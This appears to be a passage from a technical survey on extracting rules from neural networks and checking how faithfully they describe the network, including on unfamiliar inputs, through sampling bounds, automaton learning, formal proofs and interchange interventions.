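Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls the conflict between matching the network and doing the task well the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When the network gets an input wrong, revising the rules to match it lowers their accuracy, while revising them to be correct lowers their fidelity. Rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy, so making rules that are more accurate than the network match it completely would lower their accuracy to the network's level.

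Zhou argues that researchers had confused two projects. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the aim is an accurate, readable model and the network is only a tool for finding it, so he would drop fidelity from the criteria. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the aim is to understand the network, and he would drop accuracy instead. He regards rules that are more accurate than the network as undesirable in this second project because they can't show how the network works.

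Matching the network conflicts with doing the task well only on inputs that the network gets wrong. On all other inputs, a rule set that matches the network is also correct. If a network is 95% accurate and a rule set matches it on 80% of inputs, most changes that improve the match would also make the rules more accurate. The conflict becomes significant only when the rules already match the network closely or the network makes many errors.

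Zhou also goes too far in calling accuracy useless for understanding a network. It shouldn't be the target, but without true labels we can't tell whether the rules reproduce the network's mistakes. Suppose a network is 90% accurate on a two-class task, and we have two rule sets of similar size:

| | Agreement with network | Task accuracy | Share of network's errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set A | 97% | 89% | 90% |
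| Rule set B | 92% | 94% | 40% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two and the network's accuracy. Rule set B would be the better replacement for the network. But someone who used rule set B to decide when to overrule the network would miss six in ten of the network's mistakes, because the rules give the right answer on those inputs.

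## Does agreement on familiar inputs carry over to unfamiliar ones?

Agreement sometimes carries over, but a score on familiar inputs can't show when. The rules and the network can match on every input a test is likely to include and still behave differently elsewhere. This matters because people often read extracted rules to find out what a network will do in cases nobody has tried yet, such as patients from another hospital.

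Suppose a network reads a string of opening and closing brackets and outputs whether every bracket has been closed. It keeps an exact count of the open brackets and ignores a closing bracket when none are open. The rules extracted from it are an automaton with 11 states, one for each count from 0 to 10. If another bracket opens when 10 are already open, the automaton stays at 10, so its count is one too low.

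The two agree on every string of up to 20 brackets. Among the 2,097,152 strings of 21 brackets, they disagree on exactly one, which has eleven opening brackets followed by ten closing ones. The table gives the proxy error for random strings in which opening and closing brackets are equally likely.

| Length of string | Proxy error |
|---|---|
| 20 or less | 0% |
| 100 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 6.6% |

At 1,000 brackets, the automaton describes the network worse than a rule that always answers "not all closed", which has a proxy error of only 2.5%. But if the test strings never nest brackets more than 10 deep, the automaton's proxy error is zero at any length. A claim that the automaton has 100% proxy accuracy is therefore incomplete without the length and nesting depth of the test strings.

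A test score limits the proxy error in use if the inputs in testing and in use have similar enough distributions. If no input is more than w times as likely in use as in testing, the proxy error in use is at most w times the error in testing. For example, if the error in testing is 1% and w is 5, the error in use is at most 5%. For inputs that the test could never produce, w is infinite, so the score sets no limit.

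### Nested brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether agreement holds on new inputs. They trained small transformers on 200,000 sentences made of 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. The network had to predict each closing bracket, which must match the most recent bracket still open. The test counted only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening brackets.

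Each network had two layers, with one attention head per layer. An attention head lets each position in a sentence draw information from earlier positions. Every position produces a "query" and a "key", each a list of 32 numbers, and the head gives most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. In the trained networks, the first layer seemed to compute how deeply each bracket was nested. The second used that depth to find the most recent open bracket.

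Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways and left the rest of the network alone:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most. They kept the first few directions and dropped the others.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups and replaces each one with the centre of its group. Researchers have long used this step to extract discrete rules from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time.
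- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the best-matching key.

The researchers calculated the SVD and the clusters from 1,000 training sentences; one-hot attention needs no data. They then measured proxy accuracy, which is how often the simplified and original networks predicted the same bracket. They also measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two networks' attention patterns, which shows whether both attend to the same positions.

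The test sets differed in structure, meaning the order of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. Each contained 20,000 sentences.

| Test set | What is new | Original network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | Only the types of bracket | 100% |
| New structures, length up to 32 | The structure | Nearly 100% |
| New structures, length over 32 | The structure | Nearly 100% |
| Greater depth | Nesting deeper than in training | About 75% |

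With four of its 32 dimensions left, the simplified network matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time on seen structures. On new structures, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Simplifying the network by clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who relied on either simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

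One-hot attention had the opposite effect. It matched the original closely on every test set except the one with greater depth, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. In some deep sentences, the original gave the most weight to the correct bracket but also gave weight to others, and predicted wrongly. One-hot attention removes that extra weight, so someone relying on it would overestimate the network's accuracy on deeper sentences. Testing only on new structures would not have revealed this.

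Friedman and colleagues call the seen structures "in-distribution", but this test set is narrower than the distribution they trained on. Only short structures tend to recur by chance, because ten pairs of brackets can be arranged in 16,796 ways and fifteen pairs in more than nine million. When they drew fresh sentences from the training distribution, almost all had new structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long new structures. An ordinary held-out test set would have revealed the disagreement. The gap on new structures mainly shows that an easy test set can hide disagreement, and deeper nesting is the better example of a change in distribution.

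### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. Each network had four layers with four attention heads per layer and was trained on about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. The test sets contained new Java functions, more deeply nested Java functions, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The researchers used SVD to simplify one head at a time. The main results cover only characters that the original network predicted correctly, so every disagreement is a mistake by the simplified network.

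Average agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the unseen languages. The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which the network can often predict from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and words that had appeared earlier in the function. For these repeated words, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on unseen languages. That head seems to be an "induction head", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Still, 75% is poor, so testing on Java alone would have shown that the simplification had failed.

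There was no discernible gap on the more deeply nested Java functions. Friedman and colleagues suggest that other features of human-written code also indicate which bracket comes next, so the network depends less on any one head. A further test supports this explanation. Agreement on closing brackets alone was lower on deeper functions, and the gap grew somewhat when the researchers randomly reassigned the bracket types and added more types.

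They also found no gap in one test on SCAN, a data set of instructions such as "turn thrice" that a network must convert into commands. The test combined "jump" with other words, although the network had seen "jump" only by itself in training. Earlier research had found that networks that generalise well represent "jump" much like other verbs. If this network did too, directions calculated from the other verbs would also work for "jump". A test on longer SCAN sequences showed a small gap.

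### Why simplification loses information that new inputs need

SVD keeps the features that vary most, even though others may affect the output more. Suppose one feature accounts for 95% of the variation in a network's keys and another for 2%. If the second feature decides the output for one familiar input in 100, dropping it leaves agreement on familiar inputs at about 99%. If it also decides the output for one unfamiliar input in three, agreement on unfamiliar inputs can fall to 67%.

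Friedman and colleagues think something like this happened in the bracket networks. The simplified networks still represented whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but represented its exact depth less well. When these networks attended to the wrong bracket, it was typically an even number of positions from the right one. The odd-even distinction may be enough for simple sentences, while harder ones need the exact depth. The researchers suggest that adding new kinds of input to the data used for simplification might reduce the gap. This may not remove the gap, because a feature can be important for generalisation and still be weakly represented.

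Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, analyse a related problem in sparse autoencoders. The features an autoencoder learns reflect the directions in which a layer's activations are strongest on familiar inputs. New inputs can rotate those directions. To measure the change, Lim and colleagues use a matrix M, the average product of each pair of activation values. They prove that

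distance between old and new main directions ≤ (2/γ) × ‖M_new − M_old‖,

where γ is the difference in strength, on familiar inputs, between the weakest direction kept and the strongest one dropped. A small change in the activations therefore guarantees a small rotation, unless those two directions are almost equally strong. A large change permits a large rotation but doesn't imply one.

Lim and colleagues also propose a correction that rotates the features to fit the new inputs, without retraining. Each feature is then active on the same inputs as before, but its meaning may have changed, so anyone who has already described the features would need to check those descriptions.

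### From simplified networks to written rules

The proxies in Friedman and colleagues' experiments are simplified networks that differ from the original only in a single layer or head. An extracted rule set shares no parts with its network, so it could diverge further on new inputs. For example, a decision tree gives the same output however far an input value lies beyond its last threshold, even if the network's output keeps changing.

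Naming the test distribution is just as necessary for written rules. The explanation about weak features applies less directly, because rule learners don't rank features by how much they vary, but they can still fit rare inputs poorly. TREPAN chooses which node to extend next by multiplying the share of inputs that reach the node by the share of those it gets wrong. A node that receives one input in 1,000 and gets half of them wrong scores only 0.0005, so the tree may reach its size limit before TREPAN improves that node. If such inputs later become common, the proxy error will rise sharply.

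Few studies seem to have tested this directly. In Eshbaugh's housing data, agreement fell sharply in one of the two unfamiliar income groups and held in the other, but his surrogates were linear formulas, not rule sets.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, come closer to testing written rules. They rewrite the whole of a small transformer as a program in a version of RASP, a language whose operations mirror a transformer's. They then remove lines and replace learned components with simple ones where this barely changes the output. For one network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, the full program had 16,201,616 lines. Removing lines left three, which count the symbols and output the most common one.

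Huang and colleagues trained the networks on strings of fewer than 50 symbols and measured agreement on strings of up to 150. A string counts as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position tested. They call an extraction successful if at least 90% of strings match.

| Type of task | Successful extractions, networks that handle longer strings | Successful extractions, networks that don't |
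|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 9 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

So a short program can often describe a network on strings much longer than those the network was trained on. But Huang and colleagues also used the longer strings during extraction, so this doesn't show that agreement on short strings carries over to long ones. When they used only the training lengths, extraction succeeded for some networks that handle long strings badly, but the resulting programs didn't match those networks on longer strings. The 11-state bracket automaton showed the same kind of failure.

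### Cases in which agreement must carry over

Agreement is guaranteed under some conditions. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) extracts an automaton from a recurrent network, which stores information about its input so far in its hidden activations. If two strings produce identical activations, the network will respond identically to whatever follows, so the strings can share a state in the automaton. Once every further symbol leads to a state already found, the automaton matches the network on strings of any length. This guarantee comes from examining the activations rather than from a test score, and it requires them to be identical. If a method merges activations that are only close, as clustering does, small differences may grow as the string gets longer.

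*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that if two fixed-precision transformers give the same outputs on every string up to a certain length, they also do so on all longer strings. That length depends on the transformers, and checking every string up to it can be impossible in practice. With two symbols and a required length of 50, there are about 2.3 quadrillion strings to check. A 99% match on a sample doesn't satisfy the condition, and extracted rules would first have to be rewritten as a fixed-precision transformer for the result to apply.

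### Circuits tested on reworded tasks

Several recent studies have tested whether circuits still match the network on unfamiliar inputs. A circuit is a small part of a network that reproduces its behaviour on some task when researchers switch off the rest. Researchers find circuits using a particular set of inputs, as they do with extracted rules, although a circuit isn't a written rule set.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found circuits for several variants of four tasks in three language models, then tested each circuit on other variants of the same task. A circuit scores 1 if it fully reproduces the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, and 0 if it does no better than the model with the circuit switched off.

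In 43 of 136 pairs of variants, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. One of the largest failures was in a task where the model reads which object is in each of several boxes and then names the object in one of them. A circuit found using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But when the task was to complete a repeated sequence, the circuits worked in both directions for all nine pairs. The count of failures may overstate the problem, because Rai and colleagues count any drop larger than the estimated noise as a failure.

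*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also finds that circuit scores vary when prompts are rephrased and that this variation is hard to reduce. It recommends testing any claim about a task circuit on different prompt templates. Results for image classifiers are more encouraging. *Certified Circuits* (2026) finds circuits on one set of pictures, then repeats the search on altered or unusual pictures of the same things. Its method generally found more of the same components in both searches than the standard methods did, except on ImageNet-O, a set of anomalous pictures, where results varied widely for both its method and the standard ones.

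### When examples of the new inputs are available

If examples of the new inputs are available, researchers can measure proxy accuracy on them separately and also use them when extracting the rules. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found using an equal mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task.

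*ShapShift* (2026) uses a decision tree to explain why a network's average prediction changes between two groups of inputs. Part of the change occurs because more inputs reach some leaves and fewer reach others. The rest occurs because the network's average prediction changes within a leaf, which the tree can't explain. Here is a simplified example with two leaves:

| | Share of old inputs | Network's average, old | Share of new inputs | Network's average, new |
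|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf A | 80% | 0.10 | 60% | 0.10 |
| Leaf B | 20% | 0.60 | 40% | 0.70 |

The network's overall average rises from 0.20 to 0.34. If the averages within the leaves had stayed the same, inputs moving from leaf A to leaf B would have raised it by 0.10. The other 0.04 comes from the change within leaf B, where the network responds to some difference between old and new inputs that the tree doesn't test for. *ShapShift* grows the tree using both groups of inputs to keep this unexplained part small. Even when it is small, the tree and the network can still disagree on individual inputs, because opposite changes within a leaf can cancel out.

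## How can hidden disagreements be found, and can the remaining error be bounded?

A test on randomly drawn inputs can bound the proxy error even if it finds no disagreement at all. Suppose that rules and network disagree on a share p of the inputs from some distribution. The chance that n independent draws all show agreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

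After 3,000 draws without a disagreement, we can say with 95% confidence that the proxy error is below 0.1%. If it were 0.1% or more, we would see no disagreements in 3,000 draws at most one time in 20. A single disagreement in 3,000 draws raises the bound to about 0.16%.

Extraction methods often test a candidate rule set, repair it where it disagrees with the network, and test it again. Each test must use newly drawn inputs. Even then, a method that runs up to ten tests has up to ten chances of passing by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5%, each test can be allowed a risk of only 0.5%, which raises the error bound from 3/n to 5.3/n.

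### What random draws miss

The bound applies only to the distribution the sample was drawn from, and it limits the average error over that distribution. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a rare disease, and the rules disagree with the network on every such patient. A sample of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including none of them. The bound of 0.1% would still be correct, because these patients add only 0.01% to the proxy error. Bounding the error for these patients requires a separate sample of them. Agreement on all 300 patients in such a sample would bound the error for that group at 1%.

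That works only for groups that somebody thought of. The 11-state bracket automaton disagrees with its network on one of the 2,097,152 strings of 21 brackets, and a random test would need about 6.3 million draws for a 95% chance of hitting it. Someone who looked at the automaton could write the string down at once, since it is the shortest one that nests deeper than the automaton's states can track.

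Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that finding unlikely failures by sampling can require a prohibitive number of draws. They propose combining sampling with symbolic analysis, which reasons about whole sets of inputs at once. They also suggest that a network might reasonably count as robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs. That seems fair for a photo classifier but is harder to accept for a collision-warning system, which exists to deal with unlikely inputs.

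### Learning an automaton by questioning the network

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a method that deliberately searches for disagreements. The method applies to recurrent networks that accept or reject strings, and uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton by querying a teacher. L* can query the teacher to check whether a given string is accepted or whether a candidate automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

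For example, suppose the network accepts a string of brackets exactly when the brackets balance. L* first queries the shortest strings. The network accepts the empty string and rejects both "(" and ")", so L* provisionally treats "(" and ")" as the same state. Another query shows that the network accepts "()". Since "(" and ")" share a state, the first automaton also accepts "))", which the teacher returns as a counterexample.

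L* now adds ")" to each string and checks whether the network accepts the result. The network accepts "()" but not "))", so L* separates "(" from ")". The new automaton is right about brackets that aren't nested, but it rejects "(())", which becomes the next counterexample. This counterexample and the previous one are also the first two that Weiss and colleagues list for one of their bracket networks.

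A trained network can easily play the teacher for the first type of question, because one can simply run it on the string. The other type is hard, since nobody can run a network on every possible string. Weiss and colleagues handle it by building a second, cruder automaton from the network's hidden activations. The method divides the space of possible activations into regions and treats each region as one state, starting with a single region. It then follows the L* automaton and the cruder one in parallel, symbol by symbol, and looks for two kinds of conflict:

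- The network and the L* automaton classify a string differently. That string is a counterexample.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the L* automaton. L* never proposes more states than it needs, so some ending must separate those two states. The method adds this ending to both strings and runs the network on them. If the network contradicts the L* automaton, the method has found a counterexample. If it doesn't, the region was too large, and the method splits it.

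The search stops when the two automata agree. Every counterexample is genuine because the network itself has classified the string, so each state in the L* automaton is justified by some behaviour of the network.

But Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either is equivalent to the network. The cruder automaton takes its transitions from a single sample in each region, so both automata can miss the same behaviour. To make this less likely, the method makes the first split large and gives the teacher one accepted and one rejected string from the start.

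Searching for disagreements doesn't always help. Weiss and colleagues ran 54 extractions from networks trained on small random languages. In 36 of them, the search converged on exactly the language the network was trained to recognise. In another, it converged on a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. The published agreement on strings of ten symbols is 92.96%, averaged over this network and two others. If the other two automata matched their networks perfectly, the two-state one agreed with its network on only about 79% of those strings.

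### Brackets, digits and email addresses

Weiss and colleagues compared their search with random sampling on two networks that recognise balanced brackets scattered among the 26 letters. The networks, a GRU and an LSTM (two standard recurrent designs), correctly classified all of their roughly 44,700 training strings, which had brackets nested up to 11 deep. They ran L* on each network for up to 400 seconds, taking counterexamples either from the second automaton or from random strings, up to 1,000 of each length.

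| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement on training strings | Deepest nesting handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Second automaton | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Second automaton | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

Each counterexample generally added one more level of nesting to the automaton that L* built, but random strings seldom contain nested brackets. For example, only one of the 614,656 possible four-symbol strings is "(())". Once an automaton can handle two or three levels, it agrees with the network on almost every random string, so a random test would give it a high score and a tight bound on its error. Yet the GRU's two-level automaton is wrong on about one training string in eight. The bound would still be correct for random strings, but deep nesting almost never occurs in them.

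A wrong description can match a network on every training and test string. Weiss and colleagues trained another network, an LSTM, to accept strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters scattered among them. It classified all 20,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the automaton for exactly this language. That automaton matches the network on all 22,000 strings, because both classify them all correctly. The test strings alone would bound its proxy error at 0.15%.

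The search went on for another 85 seconds and found that the network accepts "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. By the end of the 400 seconds, the automaton had 118 states. It agreed with the network on every training string and on more than 99.9% of random strings at each length tested, but the search still hadn't converged.

The search found faults in an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses, but it did not produce a usable description of the network. This LSTM also classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that it accepts "25.net" and "5x.nem", neither of which has an @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start.

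After about three minutes, L* proposed a 134-state automaton that classified the training strings little better than chance, and the next refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton can represent what this network learned. That is plausible, but a timeout can't establish it.

Strings like "25.net" show that disagreements exist but not how common they are. The search targets disagreements, so the strings it finds aren't a random sample, and the network might misclassify one string in a thousand or one in a billion. Estimating the rate still requires random draws from a stated distribution.

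*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* criticises extraction algorithms for relying on a finite set of strings, explored outwards from the start state. It proposes using a reference language model, which assigns probabilities to strings, to judge how well the automaton approximates the network. The judgement would then at least be based on a known distribution. However, the paper also judges the approximation by how well the automaton predicts on the network's original task. By that measure, an automaton would lose credit for accepting "25.net", even though the network accepts it too.

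### Comparing strings that lead to the same state

If an automaton describes a network, the network should treat any two strings that lead to the same state the same way, whatever follows them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a test for models that predict the next token of a sequence, using tasks whose true rules form a known automaton.

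The usual check is whether the model's next token is legal. Vafa and colleagues explain why this is too easy, using a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, 99.3% of possible positions have no full column, so every move in them is legal. A model that gives every column the same probability would therefore look nearly perfect without representing anything about the board.

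Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead. In one pair that Vafa and colleagues examine, the shortest sequence that is legal from one position and illegal from the other has four moves, while a vast number of much longer sequences are legal from both. They therefore compare continuations instead of single moves. A continuation counts as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%. There are two tests:

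- *Compression* uses two prefixes (beginnings of sequences) that lead to the same state. The model passes if it accepts the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction* uses two prefixes that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the shortest distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after the correct prefix only. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing continuations that are real ones.

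For their main experiment, they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The state is the current intersection and the destination. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. The last column of the table shows how often each model still produced a valid route when every turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

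| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered distances | almost 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Without detours, all three models produced valid routes at least 96% of the time. On ordinary trips, the street map would have seemed an almost perfect description of the first model, but it would have failed after a few wrong turns.

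The compression test is strict because a pair of prefixes fails if the model accepts any continuation after one prefix but not the other. With the 1% threshold, a tiny difference in probability can cause a failure. The random-walk model failed the test for half of the states, but it still gave valid routes 74% of the time when three quarters of its turns were random. So a low compression score shows that the map doesn't describe the model exactly, but not how much the difference matters in use.

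Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models, now well out of date, on seating puzzles. The models solved between 77% and 100% of the fully specified puzzles, but treated equivalent sets of clues alike in only 8% to 53% of cases. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle and treated equivalent sets alike in 21% of cases.

All these scores compare a model with the true rules, so they measure correctness. If an automaton extracted from the network replaced the true rules, the same tests would measure how well that automaton describes the network. Any failure would give a specific string on which the automaton and the network disagree, even if the disagreement appears only many symbols later.

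### Proving that a rule always holds

A proof can rule out disagreements that a search might miss, although so far researchers have mostly proved narrow claims. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) extract rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the output is class c" and then try to prove them. A neuron is on if its output is above zero.

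Their example is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two layers of two neurons. The neurons in the first layer compute x1 − x2 and x1 + x2, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The rule is that the output is class 1 if the first of these neurons is on and the second is off. When the second neuron is off, the rest of the network only rescales the first neuron's value. The score for class 1 is then 0.5 × (x1 − x2), which is positive because the first neuron is on, and the score for class 2 is its negative. The network therefore outputs class 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs that meet the conditions.

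The rule doesn't give a class for the remaining inputs. It doesn't apply when both neurons are on, as they are for (1, 0), which the network puts in class 1, and (4, 3), which it puts in class 2. When the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around zero, the rule covers a quarter of them and 57% of those that the network puts in class 1. The proof establishes a precision of 100% but doesn't guarantee any level of recall or support.

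For larger networks, Gopinath and colleagues record which neurons in a layer are on for each example in a data set. They fit a decision tree that predicts the network's output from this record, and each leaf whose examples all have the same output becomes a candidate rule. A solver then looks for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the rule's conditions but receives a different output. The solver may find one, prove the rule by showing that none exists, or run out of time.

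They tried this on one of the networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network has 300 neurons in six layers and chooses between "clear of conflict" and four turning instructions. One candidate rule for "clear of conflict" covered about 109,000 of the 384,221 examples. The solver could prove only a narrower version, which fixed the state of 48 of the 50 neurons in the fifth layer.

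The researchers also tried narrower rules that fix the on-off state of every neuron up to a given layer. With those states fixed, that part of the network is a linear formula, so each rule amounts to a set of linear inequalities on the inputs. The solver proved 3,600 of these rules, taking about a minute for each. Together they cover 5,532 examples, or 1.4% of the data. For some other candidates, the solver reached no result in 12 hours.

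Gopinath and colleagues made the proved rules readable by finding boxes of input values that satisfy them. In one box, the intruder's distance is between 39,688 and 60,760, its direction is between 1.57 and 1.59 radians, its heading is exactly −3.14 radians, and both speeds are within given ranges. The network answers "clear of conflict" everywhere in this box. An aviation expert can check that claim, but it doesn't cover an intruder on a slightly different heading.

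The results on handwritten digits were just as patchy. Gopinath and colleagues list 22 input rules for a network of 100 neurons. Ten of the rules apply to a dozen images or fewer, and none concerns the digit 7.

### How far proof reaches now

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) releases this approach as a tool. Its rules can now use thresholds on neuron values, such as "neuron 5 is above 2,202.6", as well as on-off states. The *prove* command records the lowest and highest values of each input and each neuron in the layer across the examples that satisfy a rule. The solver then tries to prove the rule within those limits.

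If that fails, Prophecy fixes the neurons to their values on a single example and, if necessary, fixes the inputs too. The final check always succeeds because it covers only one input, whose output is already known. A report that Prophecy "proved" a rule is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which region the proof covers.

Prophecy proved a rule for the digit 5 on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, but the rule reveals almost nothing about why the network labels an image as 5. The proof succeeded at the first attempt, in 15 seconds, and the rule covers 4,332 training images and 78% of the test images that the network correctly labels as 5. Its conditions apply to the network's last layer, which has ten neurons, apparently one score per digit. The rule requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets upper limits on the other nine scores. Eight of those limits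 are below 2,202.6, so the conditions alone guarantee that 5 scores higher than eight of the other nine digits.

A rule for the digit 2 used the previous layer, where the conditions don't make the answer obvious. It covers only 18% of the corresponding test images. In 20 minutes, the solver proved that the network can't mistake inputs within the limits for 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3.

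For a much larger model, Gopinath and colleagues report tests but no proofs. They extracted rules that predict when CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, correctly tells cars from trucks. They had only 497 images, each with 263,168 activation values in the chosen layer. The rule for correct answers had a precision of 100% on the training images and 67% on the test images, which suggests that it fit chance patterns in the training images.

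Proving a rule quickly gets harder as a network grows, because each neuron can be on or off. The 300 neurons of the ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most of these in groups, but not always fast enough. It can help to split the proof at an intermediate layer. The 2019 study used its fifth-layer rule to split the proof of a safety property, after an earlier attempt had timed out at 12 hours. The longest of the resulting parallel jobs took 2 hours and 10 minutes. Compact proofs bound a model's average performance instead of proving individual rules.

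### Using a proof to tighten a sampling bound

Mangal and colleagues' idea of combining the two approaches has a simple form here. Suppose that proved rules cover a share q of the test distribution. Rules and network can't disagree there, so only the rest needs sampling. If m random draws from the rest show no disagreement, then with 95% confidence

proxy error < (1 − q) × 3/m.

With 80% coverage and 3,000 draws, the bound is 0.02%. Sampling alone would need 15,000 draws to reach it.

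The gain depends on what share of the examples the proofs cover. The 3,600 proved rules for the ACAS Xu network cover 1.4% of the examples, so after 3,000 draws they would lower the bound from 0.1% to 0.0986%. Even if the narrower fifth-layer rule still covered all of the roughly 109,000 examples, the bound would fall only to about 0.07%. About 1,200 more random draws would lower it by the same amount.

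## Does matching outputs show that the network works by the same rules?

Matching outputs doesn't show that the network works by the same rules, even if a proof covers every possible input. Craven's five-input network has two exact descriptions, and no test of outputs can favour either. One way to get evidence from inside a network is to change an intermediate value while the network is running and see what happens to the output.

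### Two exact rule sets for one network

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. A network can compute it with two hidden units, an or-unit and an and-unit. The or-unit is on when a + b is at least 1, and the and-unit is on when a + b is 2. The output unit subtracts the and-unit's value from the or-unit's value and gives 1 if the result is above 0.5.

| Input (a, b) | Or-unit | And-unit | Output |
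|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two rule sets match this network on all four inputs:

- Rule set A: the output is 1 if (a or b) and not (a and b).
- Rule set B: the output is 1 if (a and not b) or (b and not a).

On input (1, 1), both hidden units are on and the network outputs 0. If we replace the and-unit's value with 0, its value on input (0, 0), and leave the or-unit alone, the output unit calculates 1 − 0 and the network outputs 1.

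Rule set A predicts this. Its "a or b" is true on (1, 1), so setting its "a and b" to false makes it output 1. Rule set B predicts 0. Both of its terms are false on (1, 1) and on (0, 0), so replacing either term's value on (1, 1) with its value from (0, 0) changes nothing.

B's terms can't correspond to any combination of the two hidden units. The hidden units have the same values for (0, 1) as for (1, 0), but "a and not b" is true only for (1, 0).

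A different network could compute XOR the way B does, with one hidden unit for "a and not b" and another for "b and not a". B would then describe that network's mechanism and A would not. Proxy error is zero for both rule sets on both networks.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. To carry one out, we need a base input x, a source input x′, an intermediate variable v in the rules, and the part h of the network that supposedly corresponds to v. We run the network on x′ and record the value of h, then run it on x with h held at the recorded value. We do the same with v in the rules and compare the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which they agree:

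IIA = P( f(x; h ← h(x′)) = r(x; v ← v(x′)) ).

The XOR network has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source inputs for each variable. Rule set A agrees with the network on all 16 pairs for both hidden units. Rule set B agrees on 10 (62.5%), no matter which of its terms we match to which unit.

Like proxy accuracy, IIA needs a baseline. In four of the 16 pairs, the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and any rule set with zero proxy error must agree with the network. B agrees with the network on only half of the other 12 pairs.

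### Right outputs from wrong intermediate values

*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) studies systems in which a network reads an image and passes symbols to a logic program. In one standard task, the system takes two handwritten digits and outputs their sum. The only training label is the correct sum. If the network reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, the system still outputs 8.

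A network that computes XOR can get every intermediate value wrong and still give the right output. Suppose it classifies every handwritten 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Flipping both bits doesn't change their XOR, so the output is always correct. The description "read the two bits correctly, then take their XOR" would have zero proxy error but be wrong about every bit passed between the two steps.

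The mistake matters once someone reuses the network. If an engineer replaces the addition with subtraction, a network that correctly reads 3 and 5 gives −2, while one that reads both as 4 gives 0. If the engineer replaces XOR with "and", the network that flips both bits is right on only two of the four inputs.

### Many explanations of one small network

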